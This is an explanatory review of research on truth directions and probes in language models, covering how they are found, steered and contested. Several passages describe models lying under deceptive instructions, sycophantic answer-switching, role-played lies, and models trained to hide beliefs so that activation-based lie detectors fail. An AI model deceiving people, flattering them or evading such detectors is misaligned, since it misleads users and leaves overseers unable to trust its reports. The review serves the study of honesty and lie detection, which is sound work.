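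In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce the model to continue in the same way. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe on its activations was still 83.8 percent accurate. Burns and colleagues mention that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have disrupted the model's output. The result therefore does not establish that UnifiedQA imitated the errors while still representing the right answers.

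They showed that a probe can decode right answers without labels, at least in some models. They did not test whether the directions they found influence what a model does. Nothing in the loss is specific to truth, and critics later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that, in practice, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

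### Steering a model towards the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, were the first of the four groups to change the activations and observe the effect on the answers. They used LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel. They trained a separate linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3 percent accurate.

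They reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's answers. The comparison favors the probes, because they only judge a ready-made answer and can get half of them right by guessing, while the model has to produce one. Still, the model's answers were clearly worse than its activations would have allowed.

The intervention takes the 48 or so heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, the researchers compute a difference-of-means direction from true and false answers. Then, whenever the model generates a token, they change the head's activation:

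new activation = old activation + α × σ × direction

Here σ is how much activations normally vary along the direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, this raised the main score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" every time. Larger values of α produced more such replies.

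Li and colleagues also compared steering directions on LLaMA-7B itself. The score was 30.5 without steering and 31.2 with a random direction, so changing the activations at random is not enough. The difference-of-means direction raised the score to 42.3. The direction found by Contrast-Consistent Search raised it to only 33.4, which suggests that whatever that method decodes has little influence on this model's answers. The shift they learned from TruthfulQA also brought small gains on three general-knowledge tests, for example from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on questions that people typed into Google.

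This is causal evidence, but it is limited. Steering raised Alpaca's score only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent when the test was to rank a true answer above false ones. It changed what the model wrote much more than which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability. Steering might have made the model's tone more careful, or made its writing more like that of people who correct popular myths, without drawing much on its factual knowledge.

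### Truth directions in simple sentences

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose easier statements so that a model would almost certainly get them right and any failure would be a failure of the probe. Their datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

They first used patching to find where in the model to look. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements marked true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for the verdict. Then they replaced activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and recorded how far the verdict moved from "false" towards "true".

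Replacing most activations had no effect, but three groups did affect the model's verdict. One was at the name of the city, where the model presumably represents which city it is, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the verdict is already formed. The third was between them, at the statement's last word and full stop. Since changing these activations changes the verdict, they are a natural place for a representation of the statement's truth.

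Probes on these activations transferred well in the larger models. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers was more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" sentences was opposite to the one for "smaller than" sentences, whereas in the 70B model the two kinds of sentence shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models form a more abstract notion of truth. The probes were less reliable on negated sentences, and researchers still dispute how many kinds of statement a single direction covers.

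Marks and Tegmark checked whether probes trained on true and false statements were only detecting probable text. In ordinary sentences about cities, true statements tend to be the probable ones. In sentences with "not", false statements tend to be more probable, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still favours "France". A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well at identifying true statements in ordinary sentences, but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge. The probes trained on true and false statements did much better overall, so they can't be detecting only probability.

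For the causal test, they added a truth direction to the activations for false Spanish translations and subtracted it for true ones. If the model's verdict is the probability it gives to "TRUE" minus the probability it gives to "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (verdict after steering − verdict before) ÷ (usual verdict on true statements − usual verdict on false ones)

Suppose the model's usual verdicts are 0.8 for true statements and −0.7 for false ones, and steering moves the false ones to 0.5. The effect is the shift divided by the gap between the usual verdicts, or 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction from sentences about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse, even though the test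 statements were about word translations. Directions from logistic regression classified the translations about as accurately but had much weaker effects, 0.33 and 0.52.

A difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely text, which contained no factual statements, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which is awkward for the view. The close correlation between truth and probability for Spanish translations may explain this, but Marks and Tegmark list it among the results they do not understand. The prompt also asks for a verdict on truth, so the experiment shows that the direction helps to cause such verdicts on request, but not that the model uses the direction when it writes an essay. Because every statement was simple and uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark say they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

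### How a truth signal could arise in training

By 2024 there was evidence that truth directions exist, but nobody had fully explained how next-token prediction would create one. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offered part of an answer. Writers differ in reliability, so a model can group them into types, or personas, and use the type to predict whether the next claim will be true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues removed the writers and their styles and asked whether truth alone would be enough to create a truth direction.

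They start by assuming that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to appear on a page that describes the moon landing as a hoax than on most other pages. They built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. If the attributes are capitals and nationalities, one text could be "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the texts and random in the rest.

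The second attribute is easier to predict for a model that has noticed whether the first is correct. Suppose half the texts are true and there are very many possible attributes. A model that ignores the first pair can give "British" a probability of only about one half, so its loss on a true text is −log(0.5), or 0.69. A model that has recognised "France, Paris" as correct can give "British" a probability of nearly 1, with a loss near 0. It saves the same 0.69 on false texts, where it can spread all its probability over the random attributes. In general the average saving is

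−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is largest when ρ is one half and falls to about 0.06 when 99 percent of the texts are true. Even then there is some reward for tracking truth, though nothing in the training data mentions it.

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a single layer can do this:

1. The model memorises the facts. "France" now adds a prediction of "Paris" to the activation, along with a negative amount of a "France" component.
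2. "Paris" comes to add the opposite, a positive amount of "France" and a negative prediction of "Paris". In a true text the two contributions cancel. In "France, Rome" they don't, because "Rome" adds a positive amount of "Italy" and a negative prediction of "Rome", and all four pieces are left over.
3. The leftovers make the activation longer, in the geometric sense, in false texts than in true ones.
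4. The model divides every activation by its length, a standard step called normalisation. Everything else in the activation therefore shrinks more in false texts.

A small calculation shows why a linear probe can detect the result. Suppose that, before normalisation, the activation includes a marker for the token's position, of size 1 in every text, and has a squared length of 2 without leftovers. In false texts, four leftovers of size ½ raise the squared length to 3. After normalisation the marker is 1/√2 = 0.71 in true texts and 1/√3 = 0.58 in false ones, so a probe can separate them with a threshold of 0.65 on the marker. The same shrinking makes the model less confident about "British" after a false first pair, which lowers its loss.

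When Ravfogel and colleagues trained such a model with 512 subjects and 99 percent true texts, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly around batch 7,500, and the model's confidence after false pairs began to fall at about the same time. They saw the same two phases in small transformers of up to nine layers trained on English sentences, one type of fact at a time.

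The account depends on several assumptions. In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies the subject. If most texts gave Lyon as the capital of France, the model would memorise Lyon, and the mechanism would flag "France, Paris" as false. The account also assumes that false attributes are random and so never support one another, which leaves open whether training would still favour truth over a consistent body of falsehoods. Finally, it assumes that true statements tend to appear together in real text, and false statements likewise. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false, and found that two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But annotators mark an event as false when it did not happen according to the article,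 so an accurate report of two cancelled meetings would count, and the figure is weak evidence about false statements.

Large models partly fit this account. Llama-3-8B gave the correct word about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding a truth direction at one layer tended to raise that probability again. So something like this signal does affect how much the model continues false text with more falsehoods. Across published training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, a probe for the truth of the preceding sentences improved from chance to an AUROC of 0.83. Memorisation rose quickly first, as in the small models, but the second phase was more gradual and began before memorisation had levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation was responsible in this model. They present their mechanism as one way a truth signal can arise,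 and large models probably have others.

### A signal to find

Researchers now routinely extract truth directions. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how models handle circular statements, derives a truth score for each model from a direction fitted to 64 true and 64 false sums. The scores separate true from false held-out sums with an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.990. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes its direction from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are true, uses labels only to identify which end of the direction means true, and applies the method to fourteen models from six families. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, applying it to a model's activations to pick the multiple-choice answer most likely to be true.

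Supporters of the view have had to give up the idea that a single truth direction works for everything. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts, and Ying and colleagues argue that general directions exist alongside narrower ones that work better for steering. Supporters also disagree about whether activations hold knowledge that is missing from the model's answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that they consistently do, and describes a case in which a model ranked the right answer perfectly but almost never produced it, even when asked repeatedly. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not.

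That dispute does not affect the central claim, which is that pre-training produces an internal truth signal because the signal helps with prediction, without anyone having defined truth or valid information. A model whose answers always agreed with this signal would still have it. If the claim is right, people would only need to find the signal, check that it is the right one, and connect it to what the model writes.

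## The view that truth probes detect something else

Sceptics accept that probes find a real difference between the activations for true and false statements, but doubt that this difference represents truth. True sentences in easy test sets are also widely repeated, plausible and what a helpful assistant would say, so a probe could score well by detecting any of these properties instead.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

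Burns and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem with Contrast-Consistent Search, because few features besides truth should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this requirement excludes almost nothing, because for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe outputs that feature with the lowest possible loss.

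The proof simply constructs the probe. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. As before, x+ is the question with the answer "Yes" and x− is the question with "No". Define

p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

Putting these into the loss gives

loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The bracket cancels whatever h is, and the minimum is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Suppose the feature is whether the question begins with "Are":

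| Question | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are whales fish? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Canada? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe has a perfect loss and gets half the answers wrong.

A further theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe and any set of verdicts one would like it to give. Wherever its verdict differs from the desired one, replace both of its probabilities with one minus themselves, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and the loss stays the same. (This holds for a corrected version of the loss, which treats probabilities near 1 like probabilities near 0.)

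Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them because it can only use features that the activations contain in a suitable form. Whether the theorems matter in practice depends on which features training finds.

### The probe that found Alice's opinion

To test this, they used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

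Real datasets don't contain anything this odd, so the next experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave each review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the model's supposed answer. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Plots of the activations still showed a smaller separation between positive and negative reviews, so that information was present but less prominent. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a post-trained model, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before it was clear.

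In a subtler version, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt shows her doing this twice, then presents a new text without her answer. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give about companies, while classifying other topics well. Two other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on Chinchilla, and all three methods were accurate on T5-FLAN-XXL.

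The probe in the film-review experiment didn't find the right answer, and it may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice in each prompt, once as Alice's opinion and once as the answer, so the probe may only detect whether the two words match.

Collin Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They found that a probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, which suggests that labels could solve the problem. But they measured its accuracy on the examples they had trained it on, which tends to overstate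 how well a probe works.

### Why labels do not settle it

Training a probe on labels rules out the worst alternatives it might detect instead of truth, since a probe that sorts questions by their opening word will score badly against correct labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that labels still leave too many alternatives open. They found that both Burns and colleagues' probes and Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probes failed on simple variations such as negated sentences, though their conceptual argument doesn't depend on those failures.

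Herrmann and Levinstein restate the argument in a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They explain that researchers can only build a labelled dataset from settled, unambiguous facts. This excludes claims such as "humans have free will" or "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity", although a model's view would be most interesting on claims like these. Among the usable facts, the true statements are also the ones the scientific community accepts, and the ones that are both true and believed by most Westerners, so high accuracy can't show which of these properties the probe has found.

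None of this implies that models lack beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call it "a live hypothesis" that models represent whether sentences are true. They reject the popular argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. What training rewards a system for doing doesn't determine how the system does it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people came to track the truth about many things. A model could likewise track truth in order to predict text, and existing probes could still fail to show it.

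The strength of this objection depends on which other property the probe might be detecting. Marks and Tegmark could test for probability because they had sentences where it differs from truth. No one can test for scientific consensus this way, because we can't identify the truths that scientists still reject.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree.

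| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should have learned the facts | Compare them with the answers to easy, settled questions |
| Coherence | The readings follow logic and survive rewording | Check that "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann" get the same reading, and "Ann is not taller than Bob" the opposite one |
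| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and apply it unchanged to plants |
| Use | The representation helps determine the model's output | Shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether the model now recommends a newspaper for the rain |

Coherence is useful because researchers can test for it without knowing the answers. Nobody can say whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but in a coherent set of readings the probabilities of the two answers must add up to 1. The Alice experiments show that coherence isn't enough, because Alice's opinions can be as consistent as the truth.

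Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth one way for numbers and another way for cities. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such a model has beliefs in some sense, but people would have no general method of reading them.

A model trained on misleading text might reasonably come to represent a falsehood as true, just as a geologist in 1930 could reasonably reject continental drift. For their accuracy condition, Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and because true beliefs better explain a model's success. This choice matters for valid information because a representation could meet all four conditions and still have little to do with whether the model's evidence justifies a claim.

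Use is the hardest condition to test thoroughly, because nobody has a full account of how a model arrives at its output. A model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will give quite different answers. The steering experiments of Li and colleagues and of Marks and Tegmark are partial tests. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) adds behavioural evidence. Its probes, trained on ready-made true and false claims, did not reliably track whether a model's own answers were correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract an answer. The paper's explanation is that the probes detect what the model represents as true, which may be wrong. That would make such a probe less useful for checking facts but more useful for checking honesty. However, predicting a retraction doesn't show that the signal causes it.

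### Readings that change with the context

A probe's reading of a statement also depends on the text around it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one prompt, they ask whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, give premises, including that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then propose an answer. The probe assigns a probability to that answer.

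Relevant premises should change a probe's output, and they did. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises assigned an average probability of 0.78 to answers the premises supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted. But irrelevant text also changed the output. On average, premises made of random characters moved it 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated sentences moved it 0.90 times as much. When Schouten and colleagues included premises in the probe's training data, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.58, so irrelevant text still had a substantial effect.

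They also ran a causal test, which supports the view that the probes do detect truth. In Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations for a premise towards "false" without changing the text. The probability of answers that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers it contradicted rose. This suggests that the model uses a premise's position along the direction when it processes later sentences. They measured the effect with the probe, though, so the test doesn't show how much the model's written answers would change.

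Instructions can have an even larger effect than premises. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under instructions that were neutral, told them to be honest, or told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled 97 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest and neutral instructions and 10 percent under the deceptive one. Probes could predict the model's output from its activations in all three cases.

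Long and colleagues infer that the model still holds the facts when it lies and that later layers switch the answer. This is plausible, since a model that gets 90 percent of the answers wrong on purpose must have some way of telling which answers are right. But they trained their probes to predict the model's output from activations just before it answered. A direction that predicts the output under every instruction tracks the answer the model is about to give, which is usually false under the deceptive instruction. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probes detect stored facts or only the planned answer.

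### Role-play and obedience

In the most extensive test of rival explanations, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half given in character and half as ordinary assistants, and applied eight probes from earlier research. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gives as an assistant.

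Most of the probes seemed to do well, but they could have done so by recognising the prompt, since every false answer followed an instruction to play a character. So von Klinski and colleagues placed the true answers after the character's prompt as well. They also built a test that sets truth against obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which obeys it but is wrong. The table gives the AUROC of four of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B:

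| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
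| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Four earlier probes nearly always scored the wrong answer higher on the obedience test. The only earlier probe that did well on it reversed true and false on several other tests. In ordinary training data, true answers are usually also obedient, and the probes had evidently learned a good deal about obedience.

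The new probe is the best reply to the sceptics so far. Von Klinski and colleagues added training questions on which the correct answer goes against the instructions and is very improbable, so a probe could no longer succeed by tracking obedience or probability. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for that purpose, but its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive because the training data contained no characters.

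They still expect to find more confounding properties. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on their tests for obedience, probability and agreement with a character's beliefs, yet its AUROC on the characters was only 0.171, so some other property must be confounding its results. They also discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so their results can't distinguish what is true from what the model represents as true.

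A model playing a character on request may also differ from one that has learned to lie in training. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models that had learned in training to hide their beliefs but still revealed them in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector based on the models' written reasoning was still fairly accurate, at 0.82, but partly because the selection of models favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

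### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes sort statements into two groups, which leaves no place for statements about which the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025; revised 2026) argues that such statements need a class of their own. It defines a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and "neither" otherwise.

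A sceptic about this third class could object that a probability of 0.5 already represents ignorance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad answer that the output of an ordinary probe isn't a reliable probability. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model lacks the information, or that the probe can't detect it.

They wrote roughly 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. More than 6,000 concern invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." For each of 16 models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained three linear classifiers to separate true, false and "neither" statements, respectively, from the rest. A final step combines the three outputs into probabilities. The method also searches the whole sentence for the tokens that carry the signal, while most probes use only the last token.

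On average across the models, this method was more accurate than the two-way probes and transferred better to other subjects. The two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. The directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite, scoring 1.93 on a scale from 1 (both lie on a single line) to 2 (fully independent).

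The sceptics' objection also applies here. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are strange words, and a classifier could pick out the invented statements by their strangeness without detecting any lack of knowledge. This could also explain part of the 1.93, because the classifiers for "true" and "false" both had to exclude the invented statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements are stand-ins, and suggest testing the method on real gaps in a model's knowledge, such as events after its training ended.

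Their causal test avoids some of this difficulty. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", and steered it along each method's truth direction. They measured how much more the steering changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for their own direction and 0.155 for the difference-of-means direction, which had worked well when Marks and Tegmark asked a model to judge finished statements. But a two-way method that separates truth from the presence of a negation reached 0.411, so most of this improvement does not require a third class.

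## Whether one truth signal holds across subjects and tasks

If a model has a general truth signal, a probe trained on sentences about cities should also work on sums, fiction and flattery, whereas a probe that detects something else should fail on some of them. Researchers first saw such a failure on sentences containing the word "not".

### Why probes reverse on negated sentences

A probe trained only on plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" can be nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind and still get negated ones backwards, scoring "The city of Paris is not in France" above "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Levinstein and Herrmann took such failures as a sign that these probes had found something other than truth. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that a probe trained this way mixes two directions, only one of which is general.

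They took six sets of plain statements, on subjects such as cities, chemical elements and inventors, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". They then approximated each activation as

activation ≈ average for the subject + t × G + t × p × P

The value t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. G and P are directions estimated from the data. The product t × p is 1 exactly when the sentence is true with any "not" removed. So G encodes whether the whole sentence is true, and P encodes whether the city and country in it match, as Paris and France do. In plain sentences t and t × p are always equal, so a probe trained only on plain sentences learns the sum of G and P.

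Whether that sum works on negated sentences depends on which direction is stronger. Suppose activations have two numbers, with G along the first and P along the second, and a difference-of-means probe learns from the two plain sentences:

| Sentence | Activation if P is strong | Score | Activation if P is weak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
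| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 |

The same procedure gives a probe that gets both negated sentences wrong when P is strong, and one that gets all four sentences right when P is weak.

Training on both affirmative and negated sentences fixes this. On Llama-3-8B, the method of Bürger and colleagues was 94 percent accurate on subjects left out of the training data. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture did just as well, so the gain came mostly from including negated sentences rather than from the formula. The formula helped more on unfamiliar kinds of text. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", the method reached 75 percent, against 70 for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues also had the model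 play roles in 52 short scenarios, half of which gave it a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent who badly needs a sale is asked about insects in a house with hidden termites. The method distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95 percent accuracy (93.8 in the conference slides for *Truth is Universal*), compared with 79 for logistic regression. This is some evidence for a general truth signal, because a direction learned from sentences about subjects such as cities and elements also detected some lies in role-play.

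### The signal changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities was almost perfect on other such sentences. But between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC of these probes on the negated sentences was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every true one below the false ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

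The strengths of the two directions follow the same pattern. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in activations, and G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent. By layer 16, G accounted for more than P, and P's share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

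One natural reading is that the model first works out whether Paris and France belong together and only later takes account of "not". If so, the sceptics are right only about the early layers, where a probe that seems to detect truth very well is detecting an association between two names. In the middle layers, the signal still tracks truth when "not" is inserted, so it can't be mere association.

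### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements whose truth a model has to compute. In their most striking result, a probe trained at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined statements about cities. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct. Sums and sentences about cities have almost no words in common, so the probe is probably using something close to correctness.

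Probes transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. Training on lists of five raised this to 0.82. The problem began at three cities. With two, a model can check whether both are in the named country without counting. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse on sums with two, and worse again on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

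These failures may occur because the truth signal is specific to each task, or because a model of this size has not computed the answer by the time it reaches the full stop, which would leave nothing for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so they can't say how much each cause contributes. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 suggests that at least some of the failure on lists comes from poor transfer, since the five-city probe detected information that the two-city probe missed.

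The prompt around a statement also affects the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it made the direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Rewording the question barely changed the direction. When the question was kept but "Answer:" was dropped, the direction stayed close to the bare statement's. The difference seems to be between processing a statement and preparing to give a verdict on it, so a probe trained in one situation may perform poorly in the other.

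### Separate directions for separate tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns statements that a model reads. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's own answers were correct. They had three models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven collections, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a probe for each collection on the activations at the end of the answers. The probes for three general-knowledge collections also worked on one another's collections. Those for biology and for mathematical word problems mostly worked only on their own subject.

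They then compared the directions themselves by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, and the paper's title exaggerates by calling them orthogonal, meaning perpendicular. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model would nearly always have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. A value of 0.4 would therefore indicate a good deal of shared structure.

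The other test by Azizian and colleagues is stronger evidence against a shared signal. They trained a probe on six of the collections together and applied it to the seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh alone. The best weighted combination they found of the six separate directions also fell short. If the six tasks shared a general signal for correctness with the seventh, it should have appeared in these results. For answer correctness, then, the evidence favours the sceptics across distant subjects, though not within general knowledge.

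### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues think both sides are partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model contains some directions that separate true from false in almost every area, some that do so in a few areas, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on a single area picks up a mixture of these, as the plain-sentence probe picked up both G and P, so it may fail in other areas even though a general direction exists.

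They ran their main tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters and is the largest model in the transfer studies described here. Nobody has published the same tests on the much larger models that companies now sell. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions became more general as models grew, so results from models with 8 billion parameters may well understate how general these directions are in the largest models.

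Their data cover five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying:

| Kind | Truthful example | Untruthful example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 | 99 is less than 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong act wrong | Calling a wrong act "not wrong" |
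| Sycophantic lying | The user prefers the answer the model gave when asked alone, and the model repeats it | The user prefers another answer, and the model switches to it |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Told to play a dishonest person, the model makes a false statement | Told to play a dishonest person, the model makes a true statement |

In the last row, telling the truth counts as lying because the user has asked for falsehoods. This case separates what is literally true from what the user expects to hear.

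Probes tested on the kind they were trained on had an AUROC above 0.95. They also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But the probes trained on the five kinds of truth fell to about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, hardly better than guessing.

The probes transfer well to fiction and treat "Peter Pan can fly" much as they treat "Paris is the capital of France", even though nobody can fly. A direction that works across all five kinds may therefore be closer to "correct in this context" than to "true of the world". Correctness in context is useful for a model to represent, but the model would need something more to decide which contexts to rely on for valid information.

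The probe's AUROC for expectation-inverted lying is 0.55, so it does not cleanly detect either literal truth or obedience. A probe that detected only literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, because it would score the true statements higher and these count as lies, while one that detected only obedience should be near 1. The instruction to play a dishonest person apparently disturbs the signal, as instructions to deceive did in the experiments of Long and colleagues.

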